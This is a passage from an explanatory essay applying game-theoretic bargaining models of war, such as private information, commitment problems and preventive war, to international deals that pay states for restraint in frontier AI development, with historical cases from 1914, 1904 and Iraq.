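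A simple procedure can achieve an average gain of 9/64, the limit for every procedure. Buyer and seller simultaneously name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Both shade their prices. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. More rounds of haggling could not raise the average gain above 9/64.

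An outside subsidy can remove the limit, but it must average at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from making every worthwhile trade. The buyer and seller would keep the money, but their trades would produce only about 0.026 more on average than under the best unsubsidised procedure. An outsider would pay this much only if it had its own reasons to want the deal. In paid restraint, other countries that feared the same AI might have such reasons, though this is an inference.

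A profit-seeking intermediary makes agreement less likely. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls the trade earns most by allowing it only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The average gain from trade then falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker takes part of it.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) restates the theorem as applying when the parties do not know whether they have anything to gain from trading. Paid restraint fits this condition well, since frontier AI may be worth more to one state than that state's restraint is worth to the other. If both governments knew that restraint was worth more, whatever their private information, the ranges of their possible valuations would not overlap, and both would accept a fixed price between those ranges. The loss of 16 per cent may understate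 the harm from failed talks, because it leaves out the danger to every other country.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength in war

War always destroys something, so two states close to war know that some settlement would benefit both, which ought to make agreement easier to guarantee than in trade. But states can walk away later than traders can, because no court will hold them to a contract. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay therefore assume that either state can choose to fight even after it has seen the proposed terms and drawn conclusions from them. They call this voluntary agreement. In their earlier hot-line argument, by contrast, war needed the consent of both sides.

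If the costs of fighting are the only thing hidden, some procedure can always prevent war. An arbitrator could propose to divide the $100 according to the odds of winning, which both sides know. With even odds, each gets $50. Even a state with very low costs would expect slightly less than $50 from war, so both states accept, whatever their costs.

Fey and Ramsay prove that a procedure that always avoids war must give a state the same settlement on average, however resolute it is. If more resolute states got more, less resolute ones would imitate them, with no risk of war to deter them. More resolute states can expect to do better only under procedures that sometimes end in war.

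Hidden strength is harder to handle. Suppose each side's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each government knows only about its own. Two equal armies have even odds, and a strong army beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. A government with a strong army therefore gives itself a 65 per cent chance of winning, the average of 50 and 80. If the prize is worth $100 and fighting costs each side $10, war is worth $55 to that government.

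A procedure that always prevented war would have to give a government with a strong army at least $55. It would have to give the same to a government with a weak army, which could otherwise pretend to be strong. The other side would also have to receive at least $55, for a total of $110, but there is only $100 to divide. If fighting cost each side $20, it would be worth only $45 to a government with a strong army, and both sides would accept an even split.

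Fey and Ramsay prove that this pattern is general. The strongest type on each side gives itself some chance of winning. If these two chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting, no voluntary procedure can rule out war. Otherwise, some procedure can. This is the earlier condition for mutual optimism, applied to the strongest types. Hidden costs don't create this problem because they don't change the odds, so the two sides' chances of winning still add up to 1.

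A third party could again cover the shortfall, which is $10 in the example. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might do so, but when fighting costs little, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

### When a stronger programme is also more frightening

Hidden AI capability is more like hidden strength than hidden cost, because it affects both the price asked for restraint and the paying state's fear. The following extension to AI is an inference, and its numbers are again invented.

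Suppose a weak programme is worth 20 to the restraining state and stopping it is worth 50 to the paying state. For a strong programme, the figures are 60 and 100. Only the restraining state knows which it has. A deal is always worth making, because the joint gain is 30 if the programme is weak and 40 if it is strong.

A procedure that always produced a deal would have to pay both types the same amount on average, and the strong type would refuse anything below 60. The paying state would learn nothing about the programme by agreeing, so it would compare the price with the average value of restraint. If the programme is strong with a probability of 0.4, that average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, and any price from 60 to 70 works. If the probability is 0.1, the average is 55, which is less than the strong type would accept. No voluntary procedure can then guarantee a deal, even though only one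 side has private information and both governments would gain from a deal in every case.

The running example avoids this problem by fixing the value of restraint at 80. If that value instead rises with capability, agreement can be guaranteed only if restraint is worth, on average, at least as much as the strongest type would demand. In the example, that requires at least a 20 per cent chance that the programme is strong. If the paying state thinks the chance is lower, it will not pay enough to stop a strong programme.

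Even when a procedure can guarantee agreement, the paying state may not want it to. If the probability that the programme is strong is 0.4, offering 60 leaves the paying state with 10 on average, while offering 20 leaves it with 0.6 × 30 = 18. It would therefore offer 20, and a strong programme, which it fears more, would continue. The average joint loss would be 0.4 × 40 = 16, twice the loss in the running example.

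### Why long talks may end like an ultimatum

Fey and Kenkel (2019) argue in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that ultimatums like the ones in these examples are more realistic than they look, even though diplomats seldom make one offer and leave. They study crises in which one state has private information and show that a very wide range of procedures produces the same outcome as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every type of the informed state below a certain strength accepts the same settlement, and every type above it fights.

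The reason is again imitation. If two types both settled but one got better terms, the other would bargain the same way to get them. The proof covers procedures in which neither side acts at random and chance plays no part during the talks. It also assumes the talks do not change what either side would get by fighting.

Fey and Kenkel then prove that no procedure, even one that involves chance, is better for the uninformed state than an ultimatum. The running example is consistent with this result, since the paying state did better with its final offer of 20 than when a risk of collapse led both types to be honest.

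If states choose their negotiating procedures well, ultimatums should not be especially likely to end in war. Fey and Kenkel examined past crises and found no statistically significant relationship between ultimatums and war, although earlier scholars had considered ultimatums dangerous. This finding supports Fey and Kenkel's theory only weakly, since patchy data could produce the same result even if a relationship existed.

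The result probably fits a single round of AI talks better than a long series. In Fey and Kenkel's model, refusing to settle leads to war and ends the bargaining, whereas a state that refuses payment for restraint can negotiate again later.

A mediator could help by taking the choice of procedure away from the paying state, such as by proposing 70 in the running example. A mediator can also base a proposal on confidential information without disclosing that information. Fey and Kenkel cite 2015 work by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani as an example of mechanism design applied to outside mediators. But mediation is itself a procedure, and Fey and Ramsay state that their results cover arbitrators as well as direct talks. When the strongest types expect too much from fighting, a mediator who brings no money can at best reduce the risk of war.

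### Sanctions, sabotage and other options

Most of this theory allows only two endings, a settlement or a war, but governments can also impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or bomb a single building. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, call such measures hassling and show that two results from the usual models need not hold when states can use them. The results are that a state that privately expects more from war is at least as likely to fight as one that expects less, and that it never does worse overall.

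In one example, a state provoked by a rival can either go to war or hassle the rival with limited measures. If the state is weak, war is worth 0.1 to it and hassling 0.05, so it goes to war. If it is strong, war is worth 0.2 and hassling 0.3, so it hassles. The strong state avoids war because its hidden capabilities, such as a stock of cyber weapons, raise the value of hassling more than the value of war.

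In another example, the type that expects more from war is worse at hassling. It goes to war and gets 0.4, while the other type hassles and gets 0.5. A leader who hopes a war would rally the public might be the first type, because hassling through tariffs or small raids would not bring that benefit.

Kenkel and Schram's real-world example is the nuclear reactor that Israel discovered in Syria in 2006. Israel saw a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to its existence and had a secret way to disable Syrian air defences, so the usual models would predict a high risk of war. Israel used this secret capability to protect a limited air strike, which destroyed the reactor without a wider war.

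Paid restraint has the same in-between options, such as sabotage. A government that could secretly sabotage a rival's data centres would have less reason to pay for restraint, however much it feared the rival's AI. It might therefore offer little, and the rival could wrongly conclude that it was not very worried. This inference suggests that a paying state's hidden capabilities can prevent a deal as easily as a restraining state's can.

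### Proof in place of talk

The impossibility results assume that a party can lie about its type. If it could prove its type instead, the strongest type might do so to get better terms. This would start what economists call unravelling, in which the next strongest type would want to prove its type too, so as not to be mistaken for a weaker one, and so on until the other side could infer that any party that stayed silent was weak.

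It depends on the strongest type gaining from proving its type. In the running example, the strongest type does not gain if the paying state makes a single final offer. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines settings of this kind, where a party whose type becomes known gets only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria, being able to prove its type leaves that party worse off than if it could prove nothing.

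Proving a private fact can also reveal information that a rival could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could prove its army's strength by admitting inspectors, who would also discover a weak point that the country's rival could attack. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the rival makes an offer suited to a weak army. If the army is strong, the country rejects the offer and they go to war.

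AI developers face a similar problem, because evidence of what a model can do may also show how to build it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. Resolve is even harder to prove, because inspectors cannot measure it.

Even true disclosures can serve the party that makes them. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses whichever move has the best guaranteed result. The opponent truthfully commits to one of its later moves, which makes a different choice look safer to the cautious player and raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

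### AI negotiators

Governments might one day leave some of this bargaining to AI systems. Greater skill alone would not guarantee agreement, because the proofs already assume negotiators who never miscalculate. The failures arise because each side can gain by bluffing, and a more capable negotiator would be at least as good at finding a profitable bluff. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which a negotiating agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people did.

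Giving AI negotiators more information doesn't reliably help either. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten frontier models in simulated markets. Copies of the same model traded on both sides, with instructions to maximise their own gains. In one-shot auctions with three buyers and three sellers, some agents knew only how the traders ranked by value or cost, while others knew the exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains with rankings alone but 64.1 per cent with exact figures, and Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. The agents with exact figures demanded better prices, and profitable trades fell through.

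The researchers also had one buyer and one seller bargain over a single good, which is closer to paid restraint. They scored each result from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal division of the gains. When the agents learned each other's exact values, rather than only whether a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. These results are weak evidence of how often AI diplomats would fail, because a low score can mean a lopsided deal as well as no deal, and the agents were trading imaginary goods. They do show that a model can use the same information either to find a deal or to ask for more.

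AI systems might be able to control their secrets in a new way. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider negotiators that can read one another's code and commit to act on what they find. Such a program would reveal its private information only to a program that will reveal its own and carry out an agreed plan, and it would punish a program that breaks these terms. The country with the weak point could then prove its strength to a rival whose code ruled out an attack.

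These programs can provably reach any efficient outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit does not apply because nobody has to reward honesty once the information is verified. In the example with two hidden values, the cost of 43.2 would disappear, and every worthwhile deal could go through.

Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program simulate the other and, with a small probability, cooperate without checking, so the chain of simulations ends. They also suggest putting copies of the negotiators in a sealed computing environment. The copies could inspect each other fully, and the environment would delete its contents if one tried to send out anything the other side had chosen to withhold.

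DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are neither transparent enough for this nor able to make such commitments. Negotiators that different countries had built separately might be unable to interpret each other's code. They would also have to agree on which of the many efficient deals to aim for, and each side would prefer a different one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research showing that the ability to simulate an opponent can leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible.

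## Promises that the other side cannot rely on

Two governments can know everything relevant about each other and still fail to make a deal, because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no authority could enforce it. This is the commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation for war.

One way to tell a commitment problem from a private information problem is to ask what would solve it. If each government could read the other's files, a restraining state whose option was worth 20 could no longer claim it was worth 60. Reading the files would not solve a commitment problem, because both sides already know who would break the deal and when. A court that could enforce any treaty would solve the commitment problem, but a restraining state could still bluff about the payment it would accept.

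### Why a declining state may attack

The clearest case is preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger. Fearon supposes that states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 now, rises to p2 in the next period and stays there. Both states value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Fighting reduces B's payoff by cB, measured in the same units.

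1. From the second period on, A demands as much as B will tolerate. B is left with only what war would bring it by then, (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB.
2. The most that A can give B in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB] to B.
3. Attacking at once is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB to B.

B attacks if this is more than the best peace A can offer. After some cancelling, the condition becomes

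δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes everything at stake over time worth 10, and A's chance of victory will rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The left side is 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05, and (1 − δ)² is 0.01. B therefore attacks unless war would cost it at least 5, or half of everything at stake.

If war costs B 3 and A 1, for example, attacking at once leaves each with 3. A permanent split of 60 per cent for A and 40 for B would give them 6 and 4, so both would prefer it. But A would not keep to it, because from the second period on war would be worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to B, and A could demand 80 per cent of the prize. Even if A gave up the entire prize in the first period, B could expect only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 from peace, so it attacks.

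B attacks only if the jump in A's power is large. If A's chance of winning rose only from 0.4 to 0.44, B would not attack even if war cost it nothing, because 0.9 × 0.44 is less than 0.4.

B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it misjudges A's strength or expects A to attack later. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the price of oil.

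In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk it.

### When a rising state gains by holding back

A rising state can benefit from limiting its growth, because that growth may provoke an attack. Fearon says it may even have an incentive to transfer away the sources of its new strength. In the example, B attacks only if A's future chance of winning will exceed about 0.478. If A gave up enough strength to hold that chance at 0.47, B would accept peace, and A would end up with about 7 instead of 3.

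Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation". The great powers expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack it.

This resembles paid restraint, although A's reward here is that nobody attacks it. A state that is afraid of a preventive strike on its data centres should accept a smaller payment for restraint, since it gains some safety as well. But a promise to stay weak would be as hard to believe as any other promise. The rising state has to give up something it cannot quickly get back, such as chips or the factories that make them. (Applying Fearon's remark to AI is an inference.)

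### Does commitment explain more than secrecy?

Powell argued in 2006 that political scientists had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. One difficulty with that explanation is that many wars continue long after the two sides have learned about each other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Powell's other objection concerns the Second World War. In the usual models of private information, a state that knew exactly what its adversary would settle for would always concede it, because war is wasteful. Britain did the opposite, making one concession after another while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, for most of the 1930s, and becoming more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on eastern Europe, "I don't see any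 way of accommodating him".

Hitler may have misjudged Britain in 1939. On 25 August he ordered the invasion of Poland, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell accepts that uncertainty affected the timing of the war, and doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known Britain would stand firm. By the summer of 1940, however, Germany was attacking Britain because it had stood firm. Powell acknowledges that whether fully informed governments would still have fought is a counterfactual judgement, but ignorance does not easily explain the evidence from 1940.

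Powell also shows that several commitment problems have the same structure. One arises when striking first gives a large advantage. In the $100 bargain with costs of $20 each, suppose whichever side attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both that much. A state that holds back gives its rival that advantage, so waiting shifts the balance of power.

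In general, Powell finds that bargaining must break down if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus in a single period. The surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure on its own. This test is stricter than Fearon's condition, which assumes that A will later take everything B can be forced to give up. If B made the offers instead, A would get only what it could win by fighting. War would then be unavoidable in the example only if cB + 0.9cA were less than 0.5, where cA is A's cost of war. With costs of 3 and 1, the two states could stay at peace. Much of the danger in Fearon's version therefore comes from A's power to make take-it-or-leave-it demands.

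*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a different objection, which is that if a commitment problem causes a war, the fighting should solve it, or the two sides would have no reason to stop. Destroying one side would solve it, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. Explanations based on private information avoid this difficulty, because each side learns from battle how strong the other is. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had concluded that any rational explanation of war must include incomplete information.

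Leventoğlu and Slantchev disagree with Gartzke. In their model, neither side has private information, and fighting does solve the commitment problem. A state could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long war, but the threat is not credible because, once attacked, the state would want to settle as soon as possible. Each battle uses up resources and leaves less to gain from further fighting, until both sides can credibly promise to stop. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start. The model also shows that a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war, because the size of the shift depends partly on both sides' choices.

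Powell expected many real cases to involve both private information and promises that the other side cannot rely on. His argument is strongest for long wars, in which the enemies have had years to learn about each other. Governments that had never bargained over AI restraint would know much less about each other, so private information could still be the main obstacle in their early talks.

### Two ways to break an AI deal

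Either side of a paid restraint deal might break its promise, as the parties to past nuclear deals have accused each other of doing. The leader might stop paying, or the laggard might take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager's model allows for both, and the running example can show how large these dangers are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, the high type's option is worth 60 at the start but would be worth 10 after a year of restraint, because its models would be out of date and its best researchers would have left. If the paying state has promised 70 at the end of the year, it can offer 10 instead, and the restraining state has no better alternative. If the paying state pays the 70 at the start, the restraining state can keep it and still use an option worth 60. Neither government can safely go first, even if both want the deal and know each other's values exactly.

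Instalments help if the option loses its value slowly. If it lost 10 a year, the paying state could pay slightly more than 10 at the end of each year. A paying state that withheld an instalment would save that money but lose the restraint it wanted. The restraining state would lose a year's payment, but it could end its restraint with most of the option's value left.

Powell describes a result of Fearon's that supports this reasoning. Two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger, so each concession invites further demands. They still never fight if a small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes possible when one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. By analogy, an AI deal would be hardest to keep if it required one drastic step, such as scrapping a country's chip factories. Stafford and Trager's remedy, sharing technology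 so that the laggard can always rejoin the race, avoids such an abrupt change.

Keeping the peace can also become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that a state may attack for this reason even when deterrence works and power is not shifting. A government that had to pay for restraint every year might likewise come to prefer a single act of sabotage, and the state it was paying would have to take that into account before agreeing.

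### If nobody could punish the winner

In 2025, Oscar Delaney, a researcher on AI policy, applied Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and argued that commitment was the more serious problem. Delaney accepted that secrecy makes bargaining harder, but thought spies could uncover much of what a rival was hiding. Delaney saw no comparable way to make a country keep its promises after it had built superintelligence.

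A government that breaks a treaty today risks losing trade and allies. But the first country to develop superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rest of the world could not constrain it. It might outgrow every other economy, invent new weapons or make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Delaney thought such an advantage more likely than not if one country developed superintelligence alone. If a country gained this advantage, no one could enforce its earlier promises to share the benefits. Its rivals might therefore attack before it succeeded, even though a reliable promise to share would suit everyone better than a war.

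The premise that a lead would be decisive is a judgement, and it depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A six-month lead would be decisive only if superintelligence could overcome existing missiles and submarines within that time. This is possible, especially if AI is speeding up its own development, but a country might have superintelligence for some time before it could safely ignore a nuclear-armed rival.

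The argument also assumes that rivals would rather fight than live under the winner. If A's chance of victory in Fearon's model will rise from 0.5 to certainty, waiting is worth at most 1 to B, because B might get the whole prize now but could count on nothing later. Attacking is worth 5 − cB, so B attacks unless its cost of war, cB, is at least 4. A nuclear war could easily cost more than that, and might even cost more than the 10 at stake. Even certainty that A will gain a decisive advantage would therefore not make nuclear war rational, though it would make lower-cost measures such as sabotage much more attractive.

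An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a different conclusion from a similar premise. It argues that the United States and China would race to deploy unsafe systems because each would fear defeat more than a shared catastrophe. This holds only if governments do fear defeat more. A government that expected its own AI to destroy it would have little reason to win the race, as the discussion of shared danger showed.

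Finally, the winner might keep its word. If superintelligence made it enormously rich, it would give up little by sharing, and even a slight preference for honesty could be enough. But its rivals would have to rely on that preference, with no recourse if the winner broke its promise. Delaney suggests building the promise into the technology, so that the AI would refuse to help its country dominate others. To check this, the rivals would have to examine a system that its owner had strong reasons to keep secret, which brings back the problem of private information.

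If Delaney is right, a share of future AI profits would be a poor payment for restraint, because the paying state could keep everything once it had won. The state that held back would want to be paid early. It would probably also want the paying state to limit its own development, since early payment would be little protection against domination later.

### Inspectors in place of trust

MIRI's proposal would limit both sides. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. The proposal assumes that the members do not trust one another, so it relies on verification:

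- **Training.** The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections.
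- **Research.** Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or help someone evade monitoring. They would check by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holdouts could face sanctions. The security and access are a form of payment for restraint, although each side mainly gains the other's restraint.

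Verification gives the other side time to respond to cheating, though it does not remove the temptation to cheat. In Fearon's model, B attacks because A's power jumps before B can respond. If inspectors noticed a forbidden training run in its first week, the other side could resume its own programme or impose sanctions before the balance had shifted far. This link to Fearon's model is an inference, but it suggests asking whether an inspection scheme would detect cheating before the cheater could benefit.

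Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring under their scheme is designed to catch secret violations and cannot stop a country from openly withdrawing. That country might be able to move quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but the researchers judged a milder agreement more politically realistic. They also concede that the political will for even the milder agreement does not yet exist.

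Better algorithms are another threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely enough to require monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, though they dislike the idea. A ban on research is much harder to verify than limits on chips, because a researcher can have a useful idea without special equipment.

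### Where secrecy and broken promises meet

Fearon's model of preventive war takes A's growing strength as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, its threat to attack before the weapons are ready keeps the peace. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its rival with a new balance of power. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

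An invented example shows how inspections could prevent a strike. A government believes there is a 20 per cent chance that another country has a secret AI project. A strike would mean a loss of 10 for the government and would certainly stop any project, while a successful project would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is 20, so the government strikes, with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a country that was keeping its word. If inspectors would discover three out of four secret projects, a clean report would lower the chance of a project to about 6 per cent. The expected loss from waiting would then be about 6, so the government would hold off. An innocent country therefore has good reason to let the inspectors in.

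In Debs and Monteiro's argument, openness keeps the peace only because the threat of attack is believable. That threat may not be believable between nuclear powers, so a country that saw its rival openly building a dangerous system might have no good response. Delaney warns that learning more about a rival's AI could alarm a government instead of reassuring it.

Private information can also hinder a deal when the paying state cannot commit to its terms. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot commit to keeping its terms. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government then offers less. This "ratchet effect", as Fearon calls it, discourages weak rebels from accepting and can help explain why the two sides in a war often fight for long periods without making serious offers.

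The running example shows the same effect when spread over two years. Developing AI is worth 10 a year to the restraining state if it is a low type and 30 if it is a high type, and restraint is worth 40 a year to the paying state. A low type that accepts a modest offer in the first year will get only 10 in the second. If it refuses, it can gain 10 by developing its AI for a year and then collect 30 by passing for the high type. Since refusing brings it 40 in total, it will not accept less than 30 in the first year. But the high type would also accept 30, so no first-year offer is certain to be accepted by the low type alone.

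If the paying state could commit to a single two-year offer, it could offer 20, and the low type would accept. If the paying state cannot commit this way, the restraining state has a reason to hide its type even when it would like to accept the current offer.

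## What wars, experiments and nuclear bargains show

Archives eventually reveal much of what governments hid from one another, so historians can check whether secrecy contributed to a war. But they can learn only a limited amount from any one war, because the theory implies that nobody could have predicted that war.

### Why nobody can predict a single war

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) points out that governments have secrets and reasons to bluff in many disputes that end peacefully. If both governments can see something, such as the size of an army, they can allow for it in their offers, so it affects who gets what but doesn't cause a war. War happens when one government misjudges what the other would accept. Rational governments guess correctly on average, so the mistake in any particular crisis is random. Gartzke compares this with financial markets, where a share's price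 already reflects what investors know and only surprises can move it.

Gartzke illustrates the point with the $100 bargain. A's cost of fighting is $20, and A does not know B's cost. Gartzke says A should offer what the average B would just accept, which makes war and peace equally likely, but this is not true in general. Suppose B's cost could be anything from $0 to $50, with every value equally likely. The average B would just accept $25, but A does best by offering $35, because an offer of y dollars leaves A better off than war by (70 − y) × y/50 dollars on average, which is greatest when y is 35. B refuses that offer 30 per cent of the time. Gartzke's main point still holds, because A could know that the risk of war was exactly 30 per cent without knowing whether the B it faced would fight.

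Outsiders usually know even less than the governments do. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) therefore apply the same limit to policymakers who try to anticipate wars and scholars who try to explain them. Gartzke thinks the problem is worst for case studies, and likens explaining one war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Researchers can still use a case study to check whether one government misjudged another, and whether it did so because the other was hiding something, but they need many crises or repeatable experiments to show that the same secrets would lead to war again.

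### July 1914

German leaders dismissed Russia's true warnings over Serbia because Russia would have given the same warnings if it had been bluffing. By 26 July 1914 the German ambassador in London was reporting that Britain might fight alongside France and Russia. Fearon recounts that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told an assistant that Britain and France might also take German talk of war for "a bluff which they answer with a counterbluff".

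Germany was also concealing its intentions. Bethmann pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference, partly because Germany's Social Democrats might not support a war that their government seemed to have started.

Fearon adds that European leaders believed striking first would give them a large advantage. This belief probably narrowed the range of deals that both sides would have kept, so a few mobilisation orders were enough to commit them to war.

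The July Crisis is also relevant to the dispute over whether mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, its French allies and German enemies both celebrated. Yet a rational government should become less confident when it learns that its enemy is ready to fight. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, answers that a state cannot tell whether its enemy is willing to fight because it expects to win or because it cares enough to fight against poor odds.

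An invented example shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose a state is equally likely to be strong or weak and, independently, resolute or not. If only strong states fought, its readiness to fight would prove its strength. If resolute states also fight, three quarters of all states are ready to fight, and two thirds of those are strong. The enemy should then raise its estimate that the state is strong from one half to two thirds, which should reduce its confidence but need not eliminate it.

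Debs argues that Russian officials were like the resolute but weak state in that they were not confident of winning but preferred war to giving way. Nobody could learn this from their public statements, because a leader who has decided to fight will predict victory anyway to motivate the troops. French and German leaders welcomed the enemy's decision because it justified their own offensive plans.

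None of this proves that better information would have prevented the war. As Fearon acknowledges, one important school of historians holds that German leaders wanted it, and Russia's growing power gave them a motive. July 1914 is good evidence that governments discount one another's statements for the reason the theory gives, but much weaker evidence that this discounting caused the war.

### The Russo-Japanese War

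In 1904 the two sides' expectations were unusually far apart. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at 50 per cent, while Russia was nearly certain of victory. If Russia's near-certainty meant 90 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent. Under the condition for mutual optimism, a peaceful deal would then have been possible only if the combined costs of fighting exceeded 40 per cent of the value of what was at stake.

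During 1903 Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar made no real concessions. His advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as an expensive distraction, but they assumed that Japan was too weak to start one. The Japanese were also reluctant to fight. As they decided on war, their navy asked for two more weeks to even the odds at sea.

Japan concealed its strength, but that may not explain Russia's mistake. Most European observers shared the Russian view. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians derided the Japanese military, perhaps because of deliberate Japanese secrecy. But if contempt kept the Russians from looking closely, their mistake was not the rational kind that the theory describes.

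In *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, Philip Streich and Jack Levy put more weight on a commitment problem. Russia was growing stronger in East Asia as it completed the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Japan could not rely on a stronger Russia to honour an earlier bargain. A well-informed Tsar might have offered Japan a free hand in Korea, but Japan might still have attacked if it expected Russia to take the offer back a few years later.

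Japan's secrecy probably contributed to the war by helping Russia believe it could safely refuse to compromise. But the case is no longer a clean example of private information causing war.

### Iraq's hidden disarmament

Iraq is a closer precedent for paid restraint. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It made sanctions relief depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors, so the relief was a form of payment. Iraq destroyed its stocks but hid much of what it had done. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active programme to build such weapons.

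Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, concludes that the theory directs attention to the right problems but cannot explain the Iraq War. Lake considers the commitment problem real, but argues that two factors outside the theory made it impossible to solve. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send an accurate signal to several audiences at once. In Lake's view, private information was not an important obstacle, because each government had deceived itself. Lake also faults the theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war, and calls for a new theory based on how people actually behave.

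Debs and Monteiro have defended a rationalist account of the Iraq War, in which a government that cannot rule out a secret programme may attack without conclusive evidence. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, part of a later exchange, they say that they and Lake agree on much of the case. But senior American officials do not seem to have been uncertain, which is a difficulty for this account. They were wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing weapons.

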